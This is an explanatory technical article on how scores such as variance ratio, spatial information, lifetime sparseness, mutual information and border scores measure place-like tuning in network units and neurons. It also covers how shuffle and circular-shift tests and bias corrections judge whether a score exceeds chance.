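The term "explained variance" can also refer to a score whose denominator is the sum of the squared activations, without first subtracting their mean. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses this score for a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of features. A large constant in the activations raises the score. If 10 is added to all activations of the four-place unit, its mean square becomes 11² + 6 = 127, and predicting the activation from the place gives 1 − 3/127, or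 0.98. Predicting the overall mean everywhere, without using position, would already give 0.95. A few extreme samples can also dominate sums of squares. The first token of each text and a few others have enormous activations, so the paper excludes tokens whose squared norm is more than 20 times the layer's median.

These choices of denominator give quite different values for the same four-place unit:

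| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, as in Bau and colleagues | 3 ÷ 6 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of standard deviations, as in Song and Zhong but for one unit | √(3 ÷ 6) | 0.71 |
| Explained over unexplained variance, as in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | 3 ÷ 3 | 1.00 |
| Score based on raw squares, as in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* | 1 − 3 ÷ 7 | 0.57 |
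| The same, after adding 10 to every activation | 1 − 3 ÷ 127 | 0.98 |

Studies of networks that perform several tasks use other denominators. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) scales each unit's task variances so that the largest is 1, so even a barely active unit reaches 1 on some task. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses the fractional task variance, (*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ) ÷ (*V*ₐ + *V*ᵦ), where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are a unit's variances in two tasks. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows in which task the unit varies more. It would still differ from a variance ratio if the two tasks were replaced with the two halves of a room. A unit that always outputs 0 in one half and 4 in the other has a variance ratio of 1, but its fractional score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, because its output doesn't vary within either half.

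### Scattered places score the same as a single field

The variance ratio depends on each bin's mean, variance and occupancy, but not on its location. Suppose the means at the four places are 2.73, −0.73, 2.73 and −0.73 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The overall mean is still 1, and each place's mean differs from it by 1.73, so the between-position variance is still 3 and the ratio is still 0.5, even though this unit has no single field. Cutting a floor plan into squares and randomly rearranging them, along with their samples, would also leave every unit's ratio unchanged.

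Some units in trained networks have no single field. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons whose activity oscillates along a text. The clearest of them are active if and only if the token's position falls in a certain set of ranges. If researchers record only whether such a neuron is active, position explains all of the variance, whether the set is one long stretch of text or many short ones. A high variance ratio also would not distinguish place-like units from the recurrent units without localised fields in the comparison agent of *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*.

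Liu and Borisyuk used a score that does depend on how activations at neighbouring places compare. They calculated the standard deviation in every window of 5 by 5 grid points on their standardised maps and averaged the results. A low average means that nearby places have similar activations. On a grid of 30 by 30 points, a map that is high in one half and low in the other would score about 0.14, and a checkerboard would score about 1.00. Two units with these maps would have the same variance ratio if they had the same difference between high and low values and the same within-position variance. However, Liu and Borisyuk's score uses only the map, so it does not measure how much the activation varies from visit to visit.

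Arrangement does affect the variance ratio if a bin covers several places. Suppose the first two of the four places are merged into one bin and the last two into another. The alternating unit then has a mean of 1 in both bins, and its ratio falls from 0.5 to 0. The unit with a field in the fourth place has means of 0 and 2, which gives a between-position variance of 1 and a ratio of 0.17. Merging bins can lower the ratio for a given set of samples but never raise it. Ratios from different studies are therefore hard to compare if the bins differ in size.

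### Field size and the agent's time

The size of a field has a strong effect on the ratio. Let a unit average *h* inside its field and 0 outside, let a share *p* of the samples fall inside, and let the within-position variance be *v* everywhere. The overall mean is *ph*, so the between-position variance is

*p*(*h* − *ph*)² + (1 − *p*)(*ph*)² = *h*²*p*(1 − *p*)

and the variance ratio is

*h*²*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*h*²*p*(1 − *p*) + *v*)

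The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the agent spends half its time in the field. The table gives the ratio for *h* = 4 and *v* = 3. Its last column is for a unit that has the same variance of 3 inside the field but always outputs 0 outside it.

| Share of samples in the field | Between-position variance | Ratio, same variance everywhere | Ratio, silent outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
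| 10% | 1.44 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

If the variance is the same everywhere, a unit with a sharp field that covers 2% of the samples scores 0.09, while one that splits the arena in half scores 0.57. With half the contrast (*h* = 2), the unit that splits the arena would still score 0.25. The small field would need an *h* of about 14 to match 0.57. Among units that are silent outside their fields, those with small fields score slightly higher than those with large ones. The small field's low score under equal variance therefore comes from variation outside the field, where the agent spends 98% of its time. This matters for artificial units, which need not be silent outside their fields.

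Units in trained networks can have fields of very different sizes. In the maze used in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, some units responded throughout a large set of connected branches, while others responded in a smaller region or at a single dead end. In the hippocampus-inspired agent, the units of one layer become active in a built-in sequence, and units later in the sequence had broader fields. Ranking units like these by variance ratio would partly rank them by field size.

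Because *p* is a share of samples rather than of floor area, the ratio also depends on where the agent spends its time. Suppose a unit's field surrounds a goal, and an untrained agent spends 2% of its time in the field. After training, the agent goes straight to the goal and spends 25% of its time in the field. With *h* = 4 and *v* = 3 throughout, the ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.50, although the unit responds to each place exactly as before. A plot of the ratio over training could therefore make it look as if the unit had gradually become spatial.

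Researchers can correct for this by weighting every bin equally in both the between-position and the within-position variance. *p* then becomes the field's share of the floor, regardless of the agent's route. This works only if the agent visited every bin often enough to give a reliable mean and variance, and it does not remove the effect of field size. Tuning can also change when the policy changes. In the hippocampus-inspired agent, for example, place fields moved after the researchers moved the reward. Comparing the maps themselves is therefore safer than comparing two ratios.

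### When position fixes the input

An agent's position on a 10-by-10 grid can be encoded as 100 numbers, one per square, with a 1 for the current square and 0 for the others. If this is a network's only input, and the network has no memory or randomness, each unit has the same activation on every visit to a given square. With one bin per square, the within-position variance is therefore zero. The ratio is exactly 1 for every unit whose activation varies, and undefined (0 ÷ 0) for any unit whose activation never does.

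This holds for any weights, so a network with random weights scores as well as a trained one. If the values in the unit's map are unrelated to each other, as they would be for a first-layer unit with an independent random weight for each square, a linear fit on the two coordinates has an average R² of only about 0.02. A simulated camera that always points north in an unchanging room creates nearly the same situation, but the view still shifts slightly as the agent moves within a bin, so the ratios are a little below 1.

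In most experiments, something other than position also varies, and the ratio depends partly on how much it varies. Unit A in the earlier corridor example had a ratio of less than 3% because it responded much more strongly to heading than to which half of the corridor the agent was in. If the agent always faces east during the recording, the heading term is constant and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if the agent always faces east in one half and west in the other, although most of the difference in activation between the halves then comes from heading.

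Memory also adds variation, because a recurrent unit can respond differently at the same place depending on how the agent got there. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, the tuning of recurrent units could reflect the path so far, while units in a layer used for prediction could reflect the move the network was predicting. If the agent always followed the same route, much of this variation would disappear and the ratios would rise. Wang and colleagues kept random input masking on while recording from their network model of the hippocampus. This masking lowers the ratios, because activations then differ between visits even if the agent arrives the same way each time.

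A similar limit exists for combinations of variables. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as the rolls of a die with unknown biases. They describe a condition under which the activations come to depend only on the source and the latest token as a sequence gets longer. The variance within each combination of source and token then approaches zero, so a variance ratio computed over these combinations approaches 1. The latest token alone could still explain only a small share of the variance. The condition fails for sequences with a long string of matched brackets scattered among random tokens, where the network would need to track the entire bracket history.

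A variance ratio is hard to interpret without a description of the recording. Readers need to know which headings and routes occurred, whether the surroundings changed, whether the network had memory, and whether the researchers added noise or masked any inputs. For a language model, they also need to know how much the text varied at each token position.

### Reading a high or a low ratio

A high ratio is evidence that position predicts the unit's activation well under the conditions of the recording. For unit 464 of the translation network, the ratio is 0.92, so the standard deviation of the errors is √(1 − 0.92), or about 28%, of the unit's overall standard deviation. At a ratio of 0.5, it would be 71%. A high ratio does not establish that the unit has a compact field. It also does not establish that position causes the unit's activity, since another variable that changes with position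 could be the cause. Nor does it mean that an observer could infer the agent's position from the activation, since many places may share the same value.

A low ratio means that most of the unit's variation in that recording occurred between visits to the same position. The unit could still have a sharp field that the agent rarely entered, or respond strongly to position but even more strongly to heading. Its activation could also carry information about position even if its mean is the same everywhere. For example, a unit might output 1 or −1 equally often in one half of a room and always 0 in the other. Its mean is 0 everywhere, so its ratio is 0, but you can tell which half the agent is in from a single activation. Many weakly tuned units can also specify a position together.

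A low ratio doesn't show that a unit is unimportant either. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, some of the units with low spatial selectivity resembled what neuroscientists call context cells, and the role of the others remained unclear. Unit 49 of Bau and colleagues' translation network ranked fourth for its similarity to a unit in another network, although position explained only 11% of its variance and the current word 6.1%. When Bau and colleagues set the 50 units ranked highest by this measure in an English-Spanish network to zero together, translation quality fell by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

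## Other scores and what each one rewards

Neuroscientists usually score place cells by their spatial information, a measure of how unevenly a cell fires across positions. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues introduce it in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code* with the example of a rat wandering over a circular platform. If a cell fires only on the left half, where the rat spends half its time, a spike rules out the right half and so gives one bit of information about the rat's position. A spike from a cell that fires only in one quarter gives two bits, or slightly less if the cell sometimes fires elsewhere.

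### Spatial information

Let *p*(*b*) again be the occupancy of bin *b*, *R*(*b*) the cell's mean firing rate there, and *m* its overall mean rate. Then

bits per second = Σ *p*(*b*) *R*(*b*) log₂(*R*(*b*) ÷ *m*)

Bins with a rate of zero contribute nothing to the sum. Dividing the result by *m* gives bits per spike. If the left-half cell fires 10 times per second on its half, it averages 5 spikes per second overall and conveys 5 bits per second, or one bit per spike.

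This rate applies only to very short intervals. An observer gains about 0.1 bits in 20 milliseconds, but later spikes mostly duplicate the information from the first, and knowing which half the rat is on provides at most one bit.

The derivation explains this limit. Skaggs and colleagues consider an interval Δ*t* so short that the cell fires at most once. It fires with probability *R*(*b*)Δ*t* in bin *b* and *m*Δ*t* overall. The information this gives about position is the sum of a "spike" part and a "no spike" part. The "spike" part is Δ*t* times the formula above. The "no spike" part is approximately Σ *p*(*b*)(*m* − *R*(*b*))Δ*t* ÷ ln 2, which is zero because *m* is the average of the *R*(*b*) weighted by *p*(*b*). Dividing the sum by Δ*t* leaves the formula.

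Bits per spike reflect how concentrated a cell's firing is, while bits per second also reflect how much the cell fires. One of Skaggs and colleagues' clearest place cells fired 1.319 times per second and conveyed 2.40 bits per second, or 1.82 bits per spike. A cell with the same map shape but twice the firing rate would convey twice as many bits per second but the same number per spike.

Network units don't spike, so researchers use mean activation instead of firing rate, and "bits per spike" becomes bits per unit of activation. Let *q*(*b*) = *p*(*b*)*R*(*b*) ÷ *m*, the share of the unit's total activation that occurs in bin *b*. The score equals Σ *q*(*b*) log₂(*q*(*b*) ÷ *p*(*b*)), which compares where the unit is active with where the agent spends its time.

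The unit with means of 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four equally visited places has all its activation in a place that takes up a quarter of the time, so it scores log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits. If 4 is added to every activation, the means become 4, 4, 4 and 8, with an overall mean of 5, and the score is

0.75 × 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.25 × 1.6 × log₂(1.6) ≈ 0.08 bits

The variance ratio stays at 0.5. For a nerve cell, the drop makes sense, because a spike from a cell that fires everywhere gives little information about where the animal is. In a network, the next layer can cancel a constant by adjusting its bias, a fixed number added to each unit's sum, so the same drop may not reflect any change in what the network can compute.

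Bits per time step, the equivalent of bits per second, are harder to interpret. Multiplying all activations of the four-place unit by ten raises its score from 2 to 20 bits per step, although identifying one of four places takes only 2 bits. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with calcium imaging, which records a cell's activity as a glow of varying brightness. *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging* (Climer and Dombeck, 2021) notes that information scores were not designed for slow signals that vary in amplitude. *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity of temporally discontiguous inputs* (Fuchsberger, Clopath and colleagues, 2022) used the per-spike formula on calcium signals but reported the results in arbitrary units because spikes were not measured, and scores for most network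 units could be reported the same way.

Occupancy affects the two versions differently. The earlier unit averages 4 in a field around the goal, where the agent's time rises from 2% to 25% with training. Although the unit's map stays the same, its bits per spike fall from 5.6 to 2.0, which would suggest that it became less spatial, while its bits per step rise from 0.45 to 2.0, which would suggest the opposite.

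Units that score highly individually may not form a good set, because they can cover the same places. *Higher-Order Spatial Information for Self-Supervised Place Cell Learning* (Deighton, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) compares recurrent networks trained to maximise the sum of their output units' bits per spike with networks trained to maximise a joint score for pairs of units. The summed score does not penalise overlap between units. With 16 units, a linear classifier given only which units were active identified the agent's quarter of the arena correctly nearly 10% more often for the jointly trained networks. With more units, the two kinds of network did about equally well on this test.

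### Units with negative outputs

Spatial information requires non-negative means, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Many network units have negative means. The tanh function, which Cueva and Wei used in their path-integrating network, returns values between −1 and 1. GELU, a smooth function common in transformers, falls to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs.

One remedy is to rectify the activations by replacing negative values with zero, but this discards any variation below zero. A unit with means of 0, 0, 0 and −4 becomes zero everywhere and its score is undefined, while a unit with means of 0, 0, 0 and 4 scores 2 bits. In a tanh network, this difference is arbitrary because reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights flips the sign of its activation but leaves the network's output unchanged.

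The score also depends on whether researchers rectify the samples or the finished map. In one version of the four-place unit, the activation is 1.73 above or below the local mean, depending on heading. None of the means is negative, so rectifying the map changes nothing and the score is 2 bits. Rectifying the samples first changes the means to 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 and 4, and the score falls to 0.41 bits.

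The other common remedy is to add a constant so that no value is negative, but the score then depends on the constant. Suppose a tanh unit has means of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. Adding 1, because tanh values are always above −1, gives 0.05 bits. Subtracting the lowest mean, which is 0 here, leaves the map unchanged and gives 2 bits. Subtracting the lowest mean treats every unit as silent at its lowest point, so a unit that barely varies can score as high as one that varies a lot.

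Shifting also gives peaks and dips different scores. Means of 0, 0, 0 and −4 become 4, 4, 4 and 0, which score 0.42 bits, while means of 0, 0, 0 and 4 score 2 bits. In a network where units with opposite maps are about equally common, as Liu and Borisyuk found in theirs, ranking by spatial information would place one unit in each pair above the other. The variance ratio is the same for both units.

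### Lifetime sparseness

Cueva and Wei measured spatial selectivity by lifetime sparseness, a score from research on vision for how few stimuli a cell responds to. They cite an earlier paper for it and don't write out the formula. A common version, applied to the means in *N* position bins, is

[1 − (average of the means)² ÷ (average of the squared means)] ÷ (1 − 1/*N*)

Lifetime sparseness is 0 for a flat map and 1 for a unit active in a single bin. The four-place unit has an average of 1 and an average square of 4, so it scores (1 − 1/4) ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 1. Adding 4 to its activity lowers the score to 0.14. The score rewards much the same pattern as bits per spike: strong activity in a few places and silence elsewhere, whether or not those places are next to each other.

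The formula contains no logarithm, so it also works with negative means, but the result can be misleading. If a tanh unit averages −0.5 in one half of the room and 0.5 in the other, the two halves cancel. With four bins, the score is then 1.33, above the supposed maximum, even though the unit is the opposite of sparse because it is equally far from zero everywhere.

Cueva and Wei plotted lifetime sparseness against two other scores. The direction score was the difference between the highest and lowest points of a unit's direction curve, and the speed score was the steepness of a line fitted to the unit's response to speed. The three scores have different units of measurement, so the plots can show whether units with strong directional tuning tend to have weak spatial tuning, but not whether a particular unit responds more to place than to direction.

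### Mutual information with position

Spatial information is a short-interval approximation for a cell that either fires or doesn't. For a unit with continuous activation, researchers can calculate mutual information directly. They divide the activations into bins as well as the positions, and compare how often each activation bin *a* and position bin *b* occur together with how often they would if the two were independent:

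Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂[*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

Mutual information between position and binned activation works for negative activations, and adding a constant to the activations doesn't change it if the bin edges shift by the same amount. If the four-place unit always outputs exactly 0, 0, 0 and 4 in its four places, its mutual information with position is 0.81 bits. This is lower than the 2 bits per spike because mutual information is an average over all visits, including the three quarters where the unit outputs 0, which leaves three places possible.

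Maidana Capitán, Kropff and Samengo point out in *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* (2018) that information-theoretic methods make no assumptions about how responses depend on stimuli. For example, the variance ratio misses the earlier unit that outputs 1 or −1 in one half of a room and 0 in the other, but mutual information scores it at one bit.

However, this score depends strongly on the activation bins. The heading-dependent version of the four-place unit outputs −1.73 or 1.73 at the first three places and 2.27 or 5.73 at the fourth. Two bins with the boundary at 2 separate the fourth place perfectly from the others and give 0.81 bits. With the boundary at 3, half of the visits to the fourth place fall in the lower bin, and the score drops to 0.29 bits. More bins avoid this problem but leave fewer samples in each, which inflates the estimate.

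### Peaks, fields and borders

The simplest scores describe the map directly. The peak is the highest mean activity in any bin. It rewards strong activity somewhere, but a unit that is just as active everywhere has the same peak, and a noisy mean from one rarely visited bin can determine the score. The field count is the number of connected regions above a threshold. Researchers often treat a count of one as the sign of a place cell, but a unit with a high baseline can also have a single field that covers the whole room.

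The border score rewards a field that stretches along a wall and stays close to it. The score is (*c* − *d*) ÷ (*c* + *d*), which ranges from −1 to 1. Here *c* is the largest fraction of any one wall that a single field touches, and *d* is the average distance from the fields' bins to the nearest wall, weighted by firing rate and divided by half the room's shorter side.

In a room 1 m square, a uniform strip 10 cm deep along one whole wall has a *c* of 1 and a *d* of 0.09, so it scores 0.83. A place field that fills a 20 cm square in a corner scores 0.20, and any field that touches no wall scores −1. A unit with nearly the same activation everywhere also gets a fairly high score, 0.5, if its whole map exceeds the field threshold, because the "field" then covers every wall and *d* is 1/3. Researchers therefore need to check the fields of artificial units with a high baseline before they trust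 the border score. Cueva and Wei identified border units by the resemblance of their maps to published recordings from rats. The grid score similarly rewards one arrangement, a repeating triangular lattice.

Deighton and colleagues combine three properties into one place cell score: 100 times a smoothness term, plus 10 times the share of bins that are almost fully on or off, minus 10 times a term that grows with the number of active bins. The median was 0.97 for units from jointly trained networks, −0.66 for units trained on individual spatial information, and −13.28 for untrained units. However, the smoothness term in the published formula is the average difference between a map and a blurred copy of it, which is larger for rough maps, so adding it would reward roughness. The formula presumably contains a misprint, so the decoding test is better evidence for the joint score than these medians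 are.

### Mean local variance

Liu and Borisyuk standardise a 30-by-30 map and average the standard deviations in its 5-by-5 windows. They call this score the mean local variance and count lower values as more spatial.

Standardising the map removes the effect of adding a constant to the activations, multiplying them or flipping their sign, so the score works for tanh units and for inverted fields. The score rewards maps with few, short edges. A map that is high in one half and low in the other scores about 0.14. A single sharp field of 5 by 5 grid points on a flat background looks far more like a place cell, but it scores about 0.29 and so counts as less spatial.

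The score uses only the averaged map, so it doesn't measure variation between visits to the same place. Smoothing also lowers the score without adding information about position. A map of pure noise, with independent values at all 900 points, scores about 0.98 before smoothing and roughly 0.45 after smoothing with a Gaussian whose σ is three grid points. Scores are therefore comparable only between maps with the same smoothing and similar numbers of visits.

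### The hippocampus-inspired agent

*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* is a case where the choice of score affects the conclusions. The agent learned from rewards to find an invisible goal in a maze using camera views. A fixed visual network and a trained layer reduced each view to 16 features, and a high threshold kept each feature silent about 97.5% of the time. Whenever a feature exceeded the threshold, it started a wave of activity along its own chain of 71 units. These chains served as the agent's memory, and a decoder with two layers of 128 units turned their activity into moves.

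The paper scores units by spatial information in bits per step, which is possible because all their activations are non-negative. It also uses entropy to measure how widely each field spreads. If the agent visits all bins equally often, a map's entropy, as usually defined, and its bits per spike add up to log₂ of the number of bins, so the two scores are not independent evidence.

Spatial information was highest for units that became active about 16 steps after the input, and it fell further along the chains, where fields were broader. It also rose from layer to layer, up to the first decoder layer. Differences in scale may explain part of that rise. From the eighth position in a chain onwards, each unit sums eight successive inputs, so its mean activation is about eight times that of the feature that drives it. If the shape of the map stayed the same, this alone would multiply the unit's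 bits per step by eight. The decline towards the end of the chains is more convincing, because mean activation hardly changes there.

To test whether spatial information mattered for behaviour, the researchers shuffled the output weights of 32 units in the first decoder layer. When they chose the lowest-scoring units, the agent still always reached the goal, in 1,065 frames on average. When they chose the highest-scoring units, the success rate fell by 4.9% and the average route took 2,794 frames. But scores in bits per step are higher for units with a high mean activation, and shuffling the output weights of strongly active units could do more damage whatever they encode. Comparing groups with equal mean activation would rule this out.

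The comparison agent had a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a standard recurrent layer with trainable gates that control what it stores. Its maps had no localised fields. LSTM outputs range from −1 to 1, so spatial information would be a poor basis for comparing the agents. The correlation between a layer's full activation patterns at two places works for both. In the hippocampus-inspired agent, this correlation depended on the distance between the places in every layer, most clearly in the first decoder layer. In the LSTM agent, it depended little on distance in most layers, and in the LSTM's outputs the dependence varied strongly with direction.

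These differences can't be attributed to the memory layer alone, because the LSTM agent also differed in receiving its features without the threshold. The LSTM reached a success rate of 0.93 without the threshold but only 0.56 with it, while the hippocampus-inspired agent reached 0.86. The two agents whose maps the paper compares also took different routes, and the LSTM agent's paths converged less before the goal.

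### Comparing the scores

In the table, "noise" means variation between visits to the same place. "Only via the map" means that noise matters only if there are too few visits to average it out.

| Score | Input needed | Adding a positive constant | Arrangement of places | Noise | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | Samples and positions | No effect | No effect | Lowers it | High means a compact field |
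| Spatial information, per spike | Non-negative map, occupancy | Lowers it | No effect | Only via the map | High means a reliable response |
| Spatial information, per step | Non-negative map, occupancy | Lowers it | No effect | Only via the map | The value is the information gained at each step |
| Lifetime sparseness | Map, preferably non-negative | Lowers it if the map is non-negative | No effect | Only via the map | High means a single field |
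| Mutual information | Samples in activation and position bins | No effect if bins move too | No effect | Usually lowers it | The value is independent of the bins |
| Peak | Map | Raises it | No effect without smoothing | Only via the map | High means quiet elsewhere |
| Field count | Map and threshold | Can merge fields | Strong effect | Only via the map | One field means a small field |
| Border score | Map, threshold and walls | Can turn the whole room into a field | Strong effect | Only via the map | High means activity only near a wall |
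| Mean local variance | Smoothed, standardised map | No effect | Strong effect | Only via the map | Low means strong or reliable tuning |

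## Testing whether a score exceeds chance

A unit whose activation doesn't depend on position will still get a positive variance ratio and positive spatial information. Its average activation differs slightly from bin to bin by chance, and those differences raise both scores. Neither score can fall below zero, so these errors don't cancel out across units.

### The score of an untuned unit

If a unit's activations are independent draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to position, and *N* samples fall into *K* bins, the expected variance ratio is (*K* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1). For 5,000 time steps on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, that is 899 ÷ 4,999, or 0.18. Each square has 5.6 samples on average, and the mean of 5.6 independent samples has about 18% of the variance of a single sample.

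The ratios of untuned units in this example have a standard deviation of only 0.008, so almost all of them fall between 0.16 and 0.20. These ratios are about twice the 0.09 calculated earlier for a real field covering 2% of the samples.

The adjusted ratio corrects for the number of bins:

adjusted η² = 1 − (1 − η²)(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* − *K*)

For a raw ratio of 0.18, this gives 1 − 0.82 × 4,999 ÷ 4,100, which is about zero. If position really explains half of a unit's variance, the raw ratio will be about 0.59, and the adjustment reduces it to 0.50. *K* should include only the bins the agent visited. About half of all untuned units get a slightly negative adjusted ratio. Researchers should keep these negative values, since replacing them with zero would make the average for untuned units positive again.

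### Why 5,000 time steps are not 5,000 samples

Both formulas assume that the samples are independent, but successive time steps rarely are. An agent often stays in the same bin for several steps, and a recurrent unit carries over part of its previous activation. If the unit's activation happens to be high when the agent enters a bin, it will probably stay high until the agent leaves, so ten samples from one visit may provide little more information than one.

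The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give equally precise averages. If consecutive activations have a correlation of *r*, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional step between them, the effective size for the overall mean is *N*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*). With *r* at 0.54, 5,000 steps are equivalent to roughly 1,500 independent samples, and the expected ratio for an untuned unit rises to 899 ÷ 1,499, or 0.6. This figure is approximate because the precision of a single bin's mean also depends on whether its samples come from one long visit or many separate ones.

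The adjusted ratio doesn't solve this problem if researchers use the number of time steps as *N*. A raw ratio of 0.6 then becomes an adjusted ratio of 0.51, so position appears to explain about half the variance of a unit whose activity doesn't depend on position.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) demonstrates the same effect with two independent series of zeros and ones. At each of 300 steps, each series had a 10% chance of switching to a randomly chosen state, so it tended to keep its value for a while. A standard test that treats the steps as independent wrongly found a relationship in most of 1,000 simulations.

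### Shuffling samples or shifting the whole series

A shuffle test replaces the formula for chance with a recomputation. Researchers break the link between a unit's activations and the agent's positions, calculate the score again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the real one, with the real score included in the count:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

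The simplest way to break the link is to shuffle the activations. This also destroys their continuity over time, so the shuffled data behave like independent samples. In the example, the shuffled ratios would average 0.18 and rarely exceed 0.20. A slowly varying but untuned unit with a ratio of 0.6 would exceed them all and appear highly significant.

A circular shift keeps the activations in order but moves the whole series in time. With a shift of 700 steps, the activation from step 1 is paired with the agent's position at step 701. Activations shifted past the end of the recording reappear at its beginning. The unit still varies just as slowly, and the agent follows the same path. The slow unit's shifted scores would therefore also be around 0.6, and its real score would no longer stand out.

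In *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) classified more cells in mouse recordings as place cells with random reordering than with circular shifts. In Grijseels and colleagues' simulations, the two methods that compare each cell with shifted versions of its own activity had error rates in line with their cut-offs of 1% and 5%.

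A very small circular shift leaves the activations almost aligned with the right positions, so a spatially selective unit still scores high. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes this problem for brain responses to natural stimuli, where the shifted correlations did not average zero and some were nearly as high as the real one. According to the paper, the method is impractical for recordings shorter than a few minutes because they offer too few sufficiently different shifts. One remedy is to require a minimum shift. *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus* shifts each cell's spikes 10,000 times, by at least 20 seconds in either direction each time.

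The method also requires stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the series stay the same throughout the recording. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that circular shifts keep false positives close to the chosen rate if both series are stationary, each loses its dependence on its past fairly quickly, and the score doesn't depend on a short stretch of data. The proof covers a version of the test in which the real score must exceed the shifted scores by a small margin, but the margin made no noticeable difference in their simulations. The control was less effective for series with a long memory. The third condition is a reason to prefer the variance ratio to the peak of a map, which can depend on a single visit to a rare bin.

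Harris's version requires only one of the two series to be stationary and avoids joining the end of a recording to its beginning. It takes a segment from the middle of one series and compares it with segments of the other that lie up to *n* steps earlier or later. Two alignments within *n* steps of each other cannot both score higher than all their neighbours, so at most one in any *n* + 1 consecutive alignments can. With *n* = 99, the real alignment must therefore score higher than all 198 others to be significant at 1%. The more obvious rule of accepting any score in the top 1% of the 199 can produce up to twice as many false positives as intended. In Harris's simulations with *n* = 19, the strict test at 5% gave a significant result for 10 of 1,000 independent pairs and 869 of 1,000 related ones.

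Agents often act in short, separate episodes. Shifting activations across episode boundaries would pair the end of one episode with the beginning of the next. For recordings from flying bats, *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* describes shifting the spikes within each flight by a separate random amount. For an artificial agent, one can also pair the activations from one episode with the positions from another of the same length. But if all episodes follow almost the same route, the swapped positions will be nearly correct, and the test will miss real tuning.

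Neuroscience studies still vary in how they test for chance. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* uses 1,000 circular shifts and a cut-off of 5%. Yagishita, Yokoi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns*, use the same number of shifts with a cut-off of 1%, and also require minimum firing rates. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, a cell must pass three tests at 5%. The first breaks the timing between activity and position, the second reorders the intervals between bursts of activity, and the third scatters the bursts at random. The third is probably the easiest to pass, so it adds little to the other two.

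### Correcting the bias in spatial information

A shuffle test can show that a score is higher than chance, but it doesn't correct the score's upward bias. Sheintuch and colleagues measured this bias in the hippocampus of nine mice that ran back and forth along a track. Although sessions lasted 20 minutes, a typical place cell was active in only about 27 time bins of 50 milliseconds. Measured spatial information fell as the researchers included more data, and it was above zero even in shifted data. One cell with little activity and no significant tuning scored higher than a more active cell with a real place field. Network units that output zero most of the time can have the same problem.

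Subtracting the average score of the shifted data seems an obvious correction, but it removes too much. Shifted activity spreads over more bins than the activity of a real place cell, and its score is therefore more biased. Sheintuch and colleagues found that the ratio between the two biases differs from cell to cell but hardly depends on the amount of data. They estimate it by comparing the full recording with a part of it. If *I* is the raw score and *S* the average score of the shifted data, then

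corrected score = *I*(full) − *S*(full) × [*I*(part) − *I*(full)] ÷ [*S*(part) − *S*(full)]

For example, suppose a cell scores 2.2 bits on half the data and 2.0 on all of it, while its shifted versions average 1.0 and 0.6. The cell's bias shrinks half as much as theirs (0.2 bits versus 0.4), so the correction subtracts half of 0.6 from 2.0 and gives 1.7 bits. Subtracting all 0.6 would give 1.4.

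The second method plots the raw score against recording time *t*, fits a curve of the form *a* + *b* ÷ (1 + *ct*), and takes *a* as the score for unlimited data. An older method fits *a* + *b*/*t* + *c*/*t*² instead, which works poorly for short recordings because it grows without limit as *t* approaches zero.

The table gives the average errors of these methods, in bits per spike, on simulated cells with known spatial information and on 20 minutes of real data. The errors on real data are calculated using the raw score from two hours of recordings of the same cells as a substitute for the true value.

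| Method | Simulated cells | Real cells |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.26 | not given |
| Subtracting the shifted score | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Older curve | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Subtracting a scaled shifted score | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| New curve | −0.05 | −0.04 |

As the bins shrank, the uncorrected scores of the raw and shifted data kept rising, while the two new estimates levelled off beyond 32 bins, each about 2.5 cm long. Extrapolated to a bin size of zero, the new estimates were 1.78 and 1.76 bits per spike, compared with 1.90 for the raw score. A raw score that rises with smaller bins is therefore weak evidence that a unit encodes position more finely.

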